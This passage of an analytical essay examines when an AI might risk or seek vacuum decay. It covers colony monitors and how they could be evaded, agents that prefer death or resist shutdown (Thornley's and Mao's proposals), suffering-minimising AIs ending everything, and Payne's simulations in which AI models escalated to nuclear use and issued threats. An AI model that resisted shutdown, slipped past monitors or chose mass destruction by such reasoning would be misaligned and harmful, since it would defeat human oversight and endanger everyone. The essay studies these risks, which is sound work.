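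An alert alone would come too late in a large galaxy. A warning from a colony 50,000 light years away would take 50,000 years to arrive, and help would take at least as long to reach the colony. The monitor would therefore need enough power to stop the colony by itself, which would make it another subagent whose goals could drift. JordanStone raises the same worry about a central enforcer, which might become corrupt or cause the disaster itself.

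Even imperfect monitors would greatly delay a decay. In the galaxy with 100 billion settled systems, monitors that stopped 99.9% of attempts would extend the time before a decay became 95% likely from 3,000 years to 3 million. Protecting the galaxy for billions of years would require far better monitors or colonies that were much less likely to make an attempt.

*What to do in a vulnerable universe* also proposes limiting each colony's resources to less than a trigger would need, with only the enforcer owning more. Several colonies could get around the limit by pooling their resources, so the enforcer would also have to watch for alliances. If colonies enforced the limit on each other instead, a few that rejected it could combine and break it.

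An AI could avoid most of these problems by sending out machines too simple to make such decisions. JordanStone describes a version of this for humans, who could harvest energy from other stars without letting any independent civilisation develop there. An AI that wanted paper clips could do the same with automatic factories that have no knowledge of quantum gravity. Although the factories would adapt poorly to surprises and might be easy for a rival to capture, they would let a careful AI settle a galaxy without creating anyone there who could run the experiment.

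## Which goals would remove the restraint?

Votes, monitors and simple factories can stop part of an AI from triggering a vacuum decay that the AI as a whole doesn't want. They don't help if the AI is indifferent to a decay or wants one. Its attitude depends on how, given its goals, it ranks a future that ends in decay against one that continues.

Let V again be the value of the AI's future without an experiment and G the gain if the experiment succeeds. Let D be the value the AI puts on a future that ends in decay. Its acceptable risk is then

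G / (V + G − D).

So far D has been sV, the part of the AI's future that survives a decay. If D equals V, the formula gives 1, so the AI would accept any risk for the smallest gain. If D is greater than V, the AI would prefer the decay to the status quo.

| What the AI wants | How it ranks a decay | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| A monument that stands as long as possible | Far worse than carrying on | Accepts only small risks for small gains |
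| A proof that it has already found | The same as carrying on | Accepts any risk for any gain |
| As little suffering as possible, where it expects a lot | Better than carrying on | Has a reason to cause a decay |

The AI with the monument is careful whether or not it values its own survival. The AI with the finished proof could easily become careful too. Suppose it would gain one unit of value from satisfying its curiosity about an experiment. If it also had a lasting interest in a monument, worth 1,000 units, the highest risk of vacuum decay it would accept would fall from 100% to about 0.1%.

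An empty universe would satisfy the goal of reducing suffering, and it would also satisfy common targets such as having the fewest accidents, errors or complaints. An AI that wanted as few car accidents as possible would have little need for vacuum decay, because it could close the roads instead. Decay would appeal more to an AI trying to prevent something that might arise anywhere, because a bubble spreads at almost the speed of light and needs no guards or repairs.

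### Agents that seek their own death

A designer could accidentally give an AI a preference for destruction. In their study of the ideal learner AIXI, Martin and colleagues considered an agent that knows exactly how its world works. They proved that if all of its possible rewards are negative and some action leads to certain, immediate death, the agent will take such an action (Theorem 8).

For an agent whose rewards are all negative, death is the best choice. Death has a value of zero because no rewards follow it, while every other action leads to negative rewards and so has a value below zero.

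This is surprising because shifting all rewards by the same amount usually doesn't affect an agent's choices. But a dead agent collects no rewards, so the shift doesn't apply to it. Suppose an agent expects ten more rounds with a reward of 0.6 each. Its future is worth 6 and death is worth 0, so it prefers to live. If its designer subtracts 1 from every reward, each round is worth −0.4 and the future is worth −4, but death is still worth 0. The agent still ranks its possible experiences in the same order, but it now prefers death to all of them.

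The designer can avoid this by representing death as a state with its own reward and lowering that reward along with the others. In the example, each round spent dead would then have a reward of −1, which is worse than the −0.4 for a round spent alive.

Martin and colleagues suggest that the effect could serve as a tripwire. An AI that wanted to die would destroy itself once it could, instead of improving itself to superintelligence. They warn that such an AI would also be dangerous, and that giving it a fairly safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) adds that such an agent, though fairly safe, would not be very useful, because it would shut itself down instead of doing its work.

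This agent would have no special reason to trigger vacuum decay. It assigns a value of zero to any certain death, so it would be indifferent between an off switch and the end of the universe if both were available at the same moment. But each extra round of life brings it negative reward, so it would prefer the off switch, which is much quicker to reach than a trigger that might need a galaxy's resources. This inference fails if someone keeps switching the agent back on and its negative rewards resume. Only a death that nobody can undo would then end them, and vacuum decay would guarantee that. This is a reason for anyone who builds such an agent to let it stay off.

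### Ending suffering by ending everything

An AI that wants to reduce suffering everywhere would not achieve its goal just by dying. The philosopher Karl Popper proposed that ethics should aim for "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all" instead of the greatest happiness. R. N. Smart replied in 1958, in *Negative Utilitarianism*, with the example of a ruler who has a weapon that can kill all of humanity instantly and painlessly. If reducing suffering is all that matters, the ruler has a duty to use it, because everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying naturally. Vacuum decay would be such a weapon, and it would also prevent any later life within its reach.

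According to Knutsson (2019), the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius made the argument in 1955 against his own theory, which held that no amount of good can make up for certain evils. So an AI could value happiness highly and still want the world to end, if it believed that some kinds of torture outweigh any amount of happiness.

A less extreme AI would weigh future suffering against future happiness. If it gave suffering ten times the weight of an equal amount of happiness, it would prefer decay when it expected more than one part in eleven of all future experience, about 9%, to be suffering. Its choice would depend on a forecast, so two AIs with the same values could disagree about whether the universe should continue.

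Knutsson replies that other theories have the same kind of problem. Traditional utilitarianism, which adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, implies that someone should kill everybody if they could replace them with beings who would be happier overall. People who find this no more acceptable than Smart's conclusion can't use Smart's example as a reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism.

This is a fair reply in a debate about which theory is true, but AIs that followed the two theories would behave very differently. An AI that followed the traditional theory might kill humans to make room for happier beings, but those beings would need somewhere to live, so it would protect the vacuum unless it expected the future to be bad on balance. An AI that cared only about suffering might have no reason to protect it.

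Some philosophers have tried to change the theory instead. *Exit Duty Generator* (Häyry, 2023) bases it on needs rather than pleasure and pain, to avoid a duty to end all sentient life. An AI with a needs-based goal might count people's need to go on living as a reason not to kill them, even painlessly. That would restrain it only if the needs of people alive now were not outweighed by all the needs that would go unmet in later generations.

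In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, JordanStone applies the idea to AI by imagining a superintelligence created to eliminate suffering on an astronomical scale, with no interest in preserving itself. It could start a vacuum decay, against which there is no defence, even if a friendly superintelligence already governed the galaxy. JordanStone thinks the most likely motive for causing such a disaster is a wish to end suffering across a galaxy.

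An AI that hated suffering would be most dangerous if it had little control over the future. If it were a singleton, it could prevent most suffering by other means, such as deciding what kinds of minds to create, so it would gain less from a decay. If it were losing to rivals it expected to cause enormous suffering, it could not do this. It would also have fewer resources to build a trigger, though it might be able to seize one.

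### Agents that ignore how long they live

Some researchers are trying to remove self-preservation so that people can always switch an AI off. Thorstad describes an earlier theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that shows why this is difficult. If an agent's preferences meet six conditions, it will prevent people from pressing its shutdown button when it expects to do better by staying on, and press the button itself when it expects to do better by being off. It will leave the button alone only if it values both outcomes exactly equally.

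Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes avoiding this by training agents to have preferences only between lives of the same length, where a life ends when the agent is shut down. Between two lives of different lengths, the agent chooses at random, however good or bad either one is. Thornley proves that, with some other plausible conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility but ignores how probable each length is. It behaves like a person who is certain that they cannot change their chance of dying at any moment.

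Thornley gives the example of an AI that wants paper clips. If it allows people to shut it down, it makes one clip now and has a 10% chance of surviving to make two more. If it resists, it makes no clip now but has a 90% chance of surviving to make two later. Resisting produces more clips on average, 1.8 instead of 1.2. But allowing shutdown produces one more clip whether the AI's life is short (one instead of none) or long (three instead of two). Thornley's agent compares only lives of the same length, so it doesn't resist.

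Thornley proposes defining shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so that such an agent would still avoid accidents. Under this definition, a robot destroyed by a car has not been shut down. In Thornley's example, a robot can cross a busy road at once, with a 50% chance of destruction, or wait one step for the road to clear. The signal will come at step 5 whether the robot crosses or waits, and even if a car destroys it, so the time of shutdown is the same in every case. Crossing is worth 2 on average and waiting is worth 3, so the robot waits.

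Vacuum decay differs from a car accident because it also destroys the people who would send the signal. Thornley assigns a separate length to lives in which the signal never arrives, and a life that ends in decay would presumably be one of these. If the signal does arrive, no decay can have happened first. Thornley doesn't say so, but these definitions imply that when the agent considers lives in which it receives the signal, a dangerous experiment seems to have only benefits.

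Suppose there is a 99% chance that people will eventually send the signal, and the agent's designers have set its utilities to give those lives the same 99% weight. An experiment has a 10% chance of causing a decay before any signal, and otherwise makes every life 2% better. If the agent's future is worth 1 without the experiment, an ordinary expected-value maximiser would value going ahead at 0.9 × 1.02, or about 0.92, so it would refuse.

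Thornley's agent would go ahead. The lives that end with a signal are all 2% better. The lives without a signal get worse, because about 92% of them now end in decay, but they have a weight of only 1%. The total comes to about 1.01, and it would stay above 1 even at a 99.9% risk of decay, because decay affects only the lives with that 1% weight.

Designers could limit the problem by giving more weight to lives without a signal. At a weight of 50%, the same experiment would score about 0.55 and the agent would refuse it. But the agent would plan as if it had an even chance of never being shut down. Defining decay as a kind of shutdown would be worse, because the agent would ignore the risk entirely.

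Thornley acknowledges a related kind of recklessness. An agent that can earn $1 honestly or steal $2 will steal, even if stealing makes early shutdown almost certain, because for any given shutdown time it gets more money by stealing. Thornley proposes shutting the agent down and retraining it to dislike stealing, but nobody could do that after a vacuum decay.

Thorstad compares the reasoning to an argument that you shouldn't pay taxes because, whether or not you go to jail, you would be better off having kept the money. That argument ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thorstad's main complaint is that the agents perform worse. An agent would choose between a long and a short life at random even if the longer life would let it collect a thousand times as many coins.

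Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents to behave in this way. The agents collected coins in small grids, where they could press a button to delay their shutdown. The training reward shrank each time an agent repeated a length of life it had already chosen. In grids they had not seen before, the agents scored about 0.75 out of 1 both for choosing lengths at random and for collecting the coins available at each length. A language model given written versions of the task scored 0.96 and 1.0 on the same measures. Shutdown was the only thing that could destroy an agent in these tests, so they don't show how such agents would treat other dangers.

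### Indifference to one's own existence

In *Existential Indifference*, Mao (2026) proposes that a superintelligent AI should have no stake in its own continuation. If two states of the world differ only in whether the AI is running, an existentially indifferent AI prefers one only to the extent that it better serves the AI's final goal.

Vacuum decay would do far more than stop the AI from running, so this definition doesn't limit how much the AI would give up to prevent it. Mao's example is an AI that wants to preserve and expand human knowledge and would let a better successor replace it without regret. Since a decay would destroy all human knowledge, this AI would be as careful as any other AI with the same goal. The definition doesn't guarantee that the AI would accept shutdown, though. Mao allows that it might resist an unjustified shutdown if its goal would suffer.

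To prevent that, Mao adds two restrictions that would weaken the AI's caution. One is to reward the AI only within separate episodes, so it has nothing to gain from later ones. Like any AI that cares only about its current task, it would have no reason to avoid a decay that came after the task ended.

The other restriction stops the AI from considering its own existence when it plans. Mao recognizes that a clever AI could get around this by calling its survival something else, such as "task continuity". A stricter rule could exclude anything correlated with the AI's survival, whatever its name, but this would include the stability of the vacuum. The AI then could not plan to avoid a decay even if it wanted to protect human knowledge.

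Mao also fine-tuned a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 500 passages in which an AI calmly accepts its own end. Afterwards, the model mentioned its future less when describing itself. One description read, "The immediacy of our conversation here is all that matters". Mao doesn't claim that the training changed the model's real goals. If it had, that would be worrying, because an AI that cares only about the present conversation no longer cares about the world or itself.

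### Accepting shutdown and avoiding decay

Making an AI care less about the future would make it more willing to accept shutdown, but also less careful to avoid triggering vacuum decay. A designer who wants both willingness and care needs something that treats shutdown and vacuum decay differently.

One option is to make the AI averse to causing a decay itself, instead of making it want the vacuum to last. An AI that wanted the vacuum to last might refuse shutdown to keep guarding against other people's experiments. An AI that only avoided causing a decay wouldn't have that reason to refuse, since it can't run experiments while it is off. The aversion would have to cover anything done by copies or machines it built.

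This could also repair Thornley's agent. Thornley's remedy for stealing works because the agent's dislike of stealing applies at the moment of the theft, so it lowers the value of every life that includes a theft, whatever its length. Similarly, designers could penalize the agent for the estimated risk of decay as soon as it runs an experiment. In the example, the 10% risk would lower the value of every life that includes the experiment by 0.1, and the gain would be only 0.02, so the agent would refuse to run it.

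The agent still needs a good estimate of the risk, and its designers would have to train the aversion into it before any dangerous experiment was possible. They would also have to judge from safe cases whether the training had worked.

### Counting only the futures one survives

An AI could want to go on existing and still ignore the danger if it counted only the futures in which it survives. The expected value of an experiment would then be V + G, whatever the probability of decay, so the AI would accept any risk short of certainty. Martin and colleagues showed that a survivor may come to believe that a dangerous world is safe, but this AI may know that the risk is 99% and consider it irrelevant.

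The idea is familiar from a thought experiment called quantum suicide. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a measurement happens, each in its own branch. Each branch has a weight equal to the probability physicists would ordinarily give that result. The physicist Max Tegmark described a gun, aimed at the experimenter, that makes a quantum measurement every second and either fires or clicks depending on the result. Onlookers will almost certainly see the experimenter die, but in some branch the experimenter survives and hears only clicks. Someone who counted only the branches they survive would consider the gun harmless.

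Vacuum decay suits this reasoning better than a gun does, because a nearby bubble would kill everyone without warning. A gun might only wound the experimenter, and if it killed them, friends would be left to grieve.

An AI that ignored the branches where the universe is destroyed might even use vacuum decay as a tool. Quantum bogosort, a programmers' joke, is a sorting method that shuffles a list by a quantum random process and destroys the universe if the list is not in order, so every surviving branch contains a sorted list. For 20 items, only about one shuffle in 2.4 billion billion puts them in order, but this AI would consider the method perfect. It could use the same method to win a war or a lottery, by triggering decay whenever it lost.

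Several objections apply to valuing outcomes in this way:

- The branches have weights, and the agent has to use them for ordinary decisions, such as betting on a quantum coin. It needs some reason to drop them when the bad result is death. If it keeps them, and gives death a value of zero, it gets the same acceptable risk as any other expected-value maximiser.
- Many goals are about the world instead of the agent. An AI that wants paper clips loses the clips in every branch that decays, whether or not it is there to notice.
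- The method takes small harms seriously and ignores the largest one. An agent that uses it would pay to avoid a slight chance of damage to one of its cameras, but nothing to avoid a 99% chance of destruction.
- Having a distant copy would make the agent more careful. If the AI has nothing beyond the bubble's reach, it accepts any risk for a 1% gain. If 16% of its future would survive there, the futures that include a decay count again, and its limit falls to about 1.2%. An agent with more to fall back on should not be more afraid of losing the rest.

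These are good reasons for a person not to think this way, but they wouldn't stop an AI that already had such values. Training might produce such values by accident. Suppose a company trains robots by trial and error and deletes the records of every run in which a robot breaks, because those records are incomplete. The training data would contain only the rewards of robots that survived, and a robot that learned from it could value risky actions as if breaking never happened. The company could prevent this by keeping the runs in which robots broke and recording a reward of zero for every step after the break, provided the other rewards were positive.

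## How have people and AI models acted when they shared the risk?

Nobody has known how to set off a vacuum decay, so no agent has had to decide whether to risk one. But people have made other decisions in which a mistake might have killed them along with everyone else, and researchers have given AI models simulated versions of such decisions. These cases are imperfect evidence about a superintelligent singleton, because the people had rivals, careers and mixed motives, and the models knew or could guess that nothing real was at stake.

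### The Trinity test

On 16 July 1945 the United States set off the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test, in the New Mexico desert. Physicists on the project had worried since 1942 that the heat might make nuclei in the air fuse. The energy released might then heat the surrounding air enough to cause more fusions, until the whole atmosphere had burned.

The reaction could spread only if hot air gained more energy from fusion than it lost as radiation. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a 1946 report in which three of the project's scientists found that the losses exceed the gains at any temperature. The reaction would die out, much as a vacuum bubble below the critical size would shrink and vanish.

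Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical work, recalled in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that his colleague Edward Teller quickly accepted that the atmosphere was safe and then had Emil Konopinski work through the problem in detail. But according to *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003), the 1946 report mentions a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than the analysis allowed, and recommends further work. The report gives no figure for the risk.

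In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, who had directed the project's laboratory in Chicago. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton had decided that the project should go ahead only if the chance of igniting the air or sea was below three in a million. He reportedly said that the calculations came out slightly lower. Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* gives the figure as one in three million, nine times smaller.

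In 2000 Bethe told Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made up the figure of about three in a million "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Kent could not see how any calculation had produced it either. But Compton never corrected Buck's account, so Kent infers that Compton did consider that risk borderline acceptable.

About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so that risk amounted to roughly 7,000 expected deaths, which may have seemed small beside the tens of millions who had died in the war. The risk looks much larger to an agent that cares about the distant future. A patient AI that would accept a risk of 2 in 10 billion to save a year would accept a risk of three in a million only if success saved it about 15,000 years.

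Compton told Buck that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. But he and Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the bomb, feared a German bomb and so pressed on while others studied the danger. Germany surrendered ten weeks before the test. By then the timetable depended partly on President Truman's coming negotiations with Stalin, so the work remained urgent.

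Some people at the test felt safer than others. Bethe told Horgan that it never occurred to him that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and that he worried only that the device would fail to start. According to The Nuclear Secrecy Blog, James Conant, one of the project's leaders, was so stunned by the length of the flash that he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

Trinity gives some support to the argument for restraint, because people who would have died with everyone else looked for the danger and calculated its size before they acted. A singleton could do the same, and with no enemy to beat it would have less reason to hurry. But the physics of hot air was well understood, whereas nobody has a theory that could settle what happens when particles collide at the Planck energy. The physicists could also correct each other, while a singleton would have only its own parts to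 check its work, and they might share its mistakes.

### How much risk the collider reviews accepted

In 1999 the Brookhaven laboratory was about to start colliding heavy nuclei. The vacuum had already survived such collisions from cosmic rays, but some people feared that the machine would make strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that contain strange quarks as well as the two kinds of quark in ordinary nuclei. If it made a stable, negatively charged one, the strangelet might fuse with nucleus after nucleus until it had consumed the Earth.

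Brookhaven's director asked four physicists to review the danger, and three theorists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, also wrote a paper. Both groups had strong theoretical reasons to think dangerous strangelets don't exist, but they also used natural evidence to calculate upper limits on the risk in case the theory was wrong. The Brookhaven group used the Moon's survival through 4.5 billion years of cosmic rays, and the CERN group used the rate at which astronomers see stars explode.

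Kent asked what those limits meant when multiplied by the six billion people then alive. The table gives the limits on the risk over ten years of running.

| Limit | Highest risk it allows | Expected deaths at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven, least cautious assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| CERN, fast destruction of the Earth | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Brookhaven, intermediate assumptions | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
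| Brookhaven, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Brookhaven, most cautious assumptions, first version | 1 in 10,000 | 600,000 |

The first version of the Brookhaven review said that even the limit of 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". The CERN paper said that the machine could safely run for 500 million years, but its own risk limit allows a 63% chance of destroying the Earth over that period.

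Kent suggested in 2015 how the Brookhaven reviewers might have gone wrong. By their most cautious figures, if the machine were almost certain to cause a disaster, cosmic rays would have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon almost certainly would not have survived. Its survival therefore rules out only a near-certain disaster. If the machine had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one, cosmic rays would have made about one dangerous strangelet on the Moon on average, and the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving.

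These limits are upper bounds on the risk, not estimates of it. The evidence behind them is consistent with no risk at all, and Kent says the risk is exactly zero if current theory is right. He judges a limit by asking whether one would go ahead if the true risk were that high. He thinks nobody would have authorised an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people.

Alvaro de Rújula, who led the CERN group, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Most people ignore a personal risk of 2 in 100 million, about an American's yearly chance of dying in a shark attack, but each of them is risking one life. Kent replies that the loss of many lives is at least as bad as the sum of the individual losses, so a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certainty of killing the expected number.

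Kent then compared the limits with British rules for nuclear waste, which aim to keep the yearly risk of an accident that might kill about five people below one in a million. By the same standard, the yearly risk of killing everyone could be at most about 1 in 10¹⁵. If future generations count, and ten billion people could live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, the maximum falls to 1 in 10²².

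Kent concedes that this leaves out the benefits of the research, which might save many lives in unforeseeable ways. Some officials preferred an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of a devastating asteroid impact, roughly one in a billion per year. Kent doesn't accept that a larger natural danger excuses an artificial one. If a factory killed 10,000 people a year, few people would excuse its owners because far more die of natural causes.

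After Kent's criticism, the Brookhaven group tightened its limits by a factor of ten, removed the word "comfortable", and said it would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. As far as Kent knew, the laboratory did not seek new authorisation for the experiment.

Even a patient AI looks reckless by the standard of the nuclear waste rules. To save a year, it would accept a risk of up to 2 in 10 billion, which is 200,000 times the yearly risk of killing everyone that those rules would imply. The rules limit the risk people may impose on strangers, whereas a misaligned AI weighs the danger only against its own future.

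### Can experts judge a risk they want to take?

In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), Eric Johnson, a law professor at the University of North Dakota, asked what a judge should do if someone sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider because it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Several people had sued, but no court had ruled on whether the danger was real. Johnson found that the usual American tests for expert evidence don't help. One test is whether others could show the expert's theory to be false, but here only the destruction of the Earth could do that. Another is whether the scientific community generally accepts the theory, but that community wanted to run the experiment.

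Cost-benefit analysis didn't help either. The judge Richard Posner had calculated that Brookhaven's machine would produce a net loss of $100 million. He assumed a one in a million chance of extinction over ten years, and his values for the research and for human lives involved a good deal of guesswork. When Johnson changed the yearly value of the research from $250 million to $350 million and the value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000, the result became a gain of $1.1 billion.

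Johnson therefore proposed that courts look at how the scientists had reached their conclusions. A judge could ask how new the theory was, how likely the work was to contain mistakes, whether group loyalty discouraged people from voicing doubts, and whether the reviewers had something to gain.

The collider's safety case did poorly on the first question. In 1999 physicists argued that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. By 2001 theorists had shown that the new collider could make them if space had extra dimensions. Physicists then argued that any such black hole would evaporate at once, but in 2004 William Unruh, a pioneer of the theory of evaporation, questioned this. By 2008 the case rested on a more complicated argument that black holes would grow too slowly to matter or, if they could grow quickly, would already have destroyed eight white dwarfs (the dense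 remains of dead stars) that astronomers can still see. The observations of five of those stars came from a single paper.

To weigh the chance of mistakes, Johnson used a formula from the philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. An expert's estimate of a risk holds only if the expert's argument is sound, so

total risk = P(sound) × (risk if sound) + P(flawed) × (risk if flawed).

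Suppose an expert puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. Medical and biology journals retract at least 6.3 of every 100,000 papers. If we use that rate as the chance that the expert's argument is flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the total risk is about 64 in a billion. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. An AI that calculated a tiny risk of vacuum decay would need to correct its estimate in the same way.

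Johnson found conflicts of interest throughout. Three of the four Brookhaven reviewers planned to run experiments on the machine and later did. The two main papers on black holes at the Large Hadron Collider had no author from outside CERN's circle. Johnson remarks that it would be a scandal if a drug company had its own employees certify a drug as safe.

Defenders of the colliders sometimes ask why physicists would endanger the Earth when they love their own children. This is the argument from shared fate, applied to people. Johnson answers that nobody suspects physicists of wanting to destroy the Earth or of thinking it likely that they will. The question is whether they would tolerate a higher risk than everyone else would, and he cites the first Brookhaven review as proof that they might. (He gives its "comfortable" risk as 1 in 5,000, following an error in Kent's paper that Kent later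 corrected to 1 in 10,000.)

Shared fate can even discourage warnings. Johnson imagines a physicist with private doubts. If the physicist speaks up and the machine turns out to be safe, colleagues will laugh. If the warning stops the machine, nobody will ever learn whether it was justified, and the physicist will get the blame for ruining a great experiment. If the physicist says nothing and the machine destroys the Earth, nobody will be left to blame or punish those responsible.

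The parts of a singleton could face the same incentives. A system that the AI rewards for designing faster ships would lose its reward if it reported a danger, and would never be penalized for hiding a danger that turned out to be real. The AI would also be the experimenter, the safety reviewer and the judge. It could copy a remedy that the physicist Francesco Calogero proposed for colliders. One team assesses the danger as objectively as possible, and another tries to prove that the experiment is dangerous. This would work only if the AI rewarded the second team for finding dangers.

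Johnson thought a disaster was unlikely and took no position on whether a court should stop the collider. It has since run for years without harm, but that doesn't show that the early reviews' standards were good enough, because a machine with a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth would almost always do the same.

### Nuclear deterrence

Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack, starting a nuclear war became close to suicide. Neither side started one, which is the best historical evidence that fear of shared destruction can restrain people who would otherwise fight.

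Shared risk almost failed to prevent war in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade of Cuba, knowing that it might lead to war. His adviser Theodore Sorensen wrote in *Kennedy* (1965) that the president later put the odds of the Soviet Union going to war at between one in three and even. On 27 October, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, recalled that the exhausted captain ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, but then talked over the situation with others, including Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's chief of staff, and the submarine surfaced instead.

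On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system showed five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more missiles and reported a false alarm. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered the satellite alarm.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, warns that the record of avoiding nuclear war may look better than it should, because people can observe only the crises that ended without one. Survival is still evidence of safety, as Thomas argued about natural catastrophes, but 80 years isn't long. If the risk had been 1% a year, the chance of surviving that long would have been 45%. The record gives 95% confidence only that the yearly risk was below about 3.7%.

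A singleton has no enemy, so it would never launch an attack because it mistook clouds for missiles, or refuse to back down because a rival was watching. But it could still have faulty instruments, like the one in Petrov's case, and its parts could face their own Cuban crisis if they split into factions. Fear may not carry over to an AI. Kennedy and Khrushchev could picture burned cities, but an AI might treat the end of everything as just another term in a calculation. The calculation could still make it careful, but only if the numbers were right.

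Nuclear war would also be less destructive than vacuum decay, which nothing nearby would survive. Leaders could hope that some of their people would survive in shelters, which may have made the risk easier to accept.

### People who build AI

The leaders of AI companies are the closest current example of people taking a risk that they say could kill them. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. All three companies kept building more capable systems. Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, said in 2024 that AI had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of ending humanity. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of things going "really, really badly", a broader outcome than extinction,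 at 25%.

A risk of 10% is about 33,000 times Compton's limit. The developers' main reason for going ahead is that others would do so anyway. Anthropic describes its work as a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers among the leaders. Suppose a company expects a 20% chance of disaster if it stays out and 18% if it takes part. By its own estimate, joining lowers the risk, even though the company then helps build the dangerous technology. But every company can reason this way, and together they make up the race that each treats as inevitable.

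Musk gave a more personal reason when xAI launched a new model in July 2025. He said he expected AI to be good for humanity, but that even if it wasn't, he would like to be alive to see it happen.

These statements show that shared fate doesn't always hold people back, even when they estimate the risk at 10% or more. The statements are weaker evidence of what the speakers believe, because a company might emphasise the danger to influence regulation or make its product sound powerful. The leaders also expect benefits that a singleton wouldn't need, such as longer lives for people who would otherwise die within decades, and they can tell themselves that they will reduce the risk before it becomes serious.

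A singleton has no competitor who will run the experiment if it doesn't, so the main reason to take the risk disappears. But Musk's wish to see what happens doesn't depend on competition. An AI that had completed its other goals could have the same wish, with nothing to weigh against it.

### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how AI models handle a risk of mutual destruction. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

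On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to an all-out nuclear strike. To imitate the confusion of real crises, the program sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one, with a probability of 5% to 15% for nuclear actions. Only the side whose action was replaced knew about the accident.

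At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of a strategic strike on the enemy's homeland. The table shows how often each model went that far in the games it played.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
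| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column covers three all-out strikes, of which only Gemini's was deliberate. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action and an accident escalated it to an all-out strike. In one of these cases, it had ordered several tactical strikes that it described as "strictly limited" to military targets. An agent that stops just short of disaster can still cause one by accident, and so could an AI that ran experiments just below what it believed to be the threshold for vacuum decay.

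Eight of the available actions were concessions, ranging from a minor one to surrender, but no model ever chose one, even when losing badly. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions. Gemini used shared fate as a threat, announcing that it would strike its opponent's cities unless the opponent stopped and adding, "we either win together or perish together".

GPT-5.2 escalated far more in games with a deadline. In games without one, it was restrained and lost every time it faced another model. It played eight games with a fixed last turn, used tactical nuclear weapons in all of them and won six. Its typical peak escalation rose from 175 to 900, on a scale where 1,000 is all-out war. We would expect this from a short time horizon, since an agent about to lose everything on the final turn has little left to protect. Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines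 from that of the scenarios that contained them, but warns that a model may look safe under one time frame and act very differently under another.

The game's rules explain some of the aggression. The side that escalated further on a turn gained territory, and a side with enough territory won. An all-out strike counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it on the same turn, so a model could win by striking alone. Real nuclear powers can usually strike back, and nobody could win anything by triggering vacuum decay. The prompts also described one leader as unpredictable and tolerant of risk. Payne replies that models given identical prompts behaved very differently, so the prompts alone can't explain the results.

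The study had no human players for comparison. Payne cites earlier work by Max Lamparth and colleagues, which found that language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. He suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev, or may have been trained on a lot of Cold War writing that treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable. The study included only 21 games, so he does not claim strong statistical confidence for every finding.

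The models were role-playing in a game that could not hurt them, so their choices are weak evidence of how an AI would treat a danger it knew to be real. A superintelligent singleton would also be far more capable than these models and would have no opponent. Still, the results weaken the hope that training an AI to be helpful and harmless will by itself make it avoid mass destruction in every setting.

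### Shutdown tests and simulated surroundings

Some models also resist shutdown in tests, but Thorstad doubts this tells us much about catastrophes, because the most thorough study was a single experiment with a harmless task.

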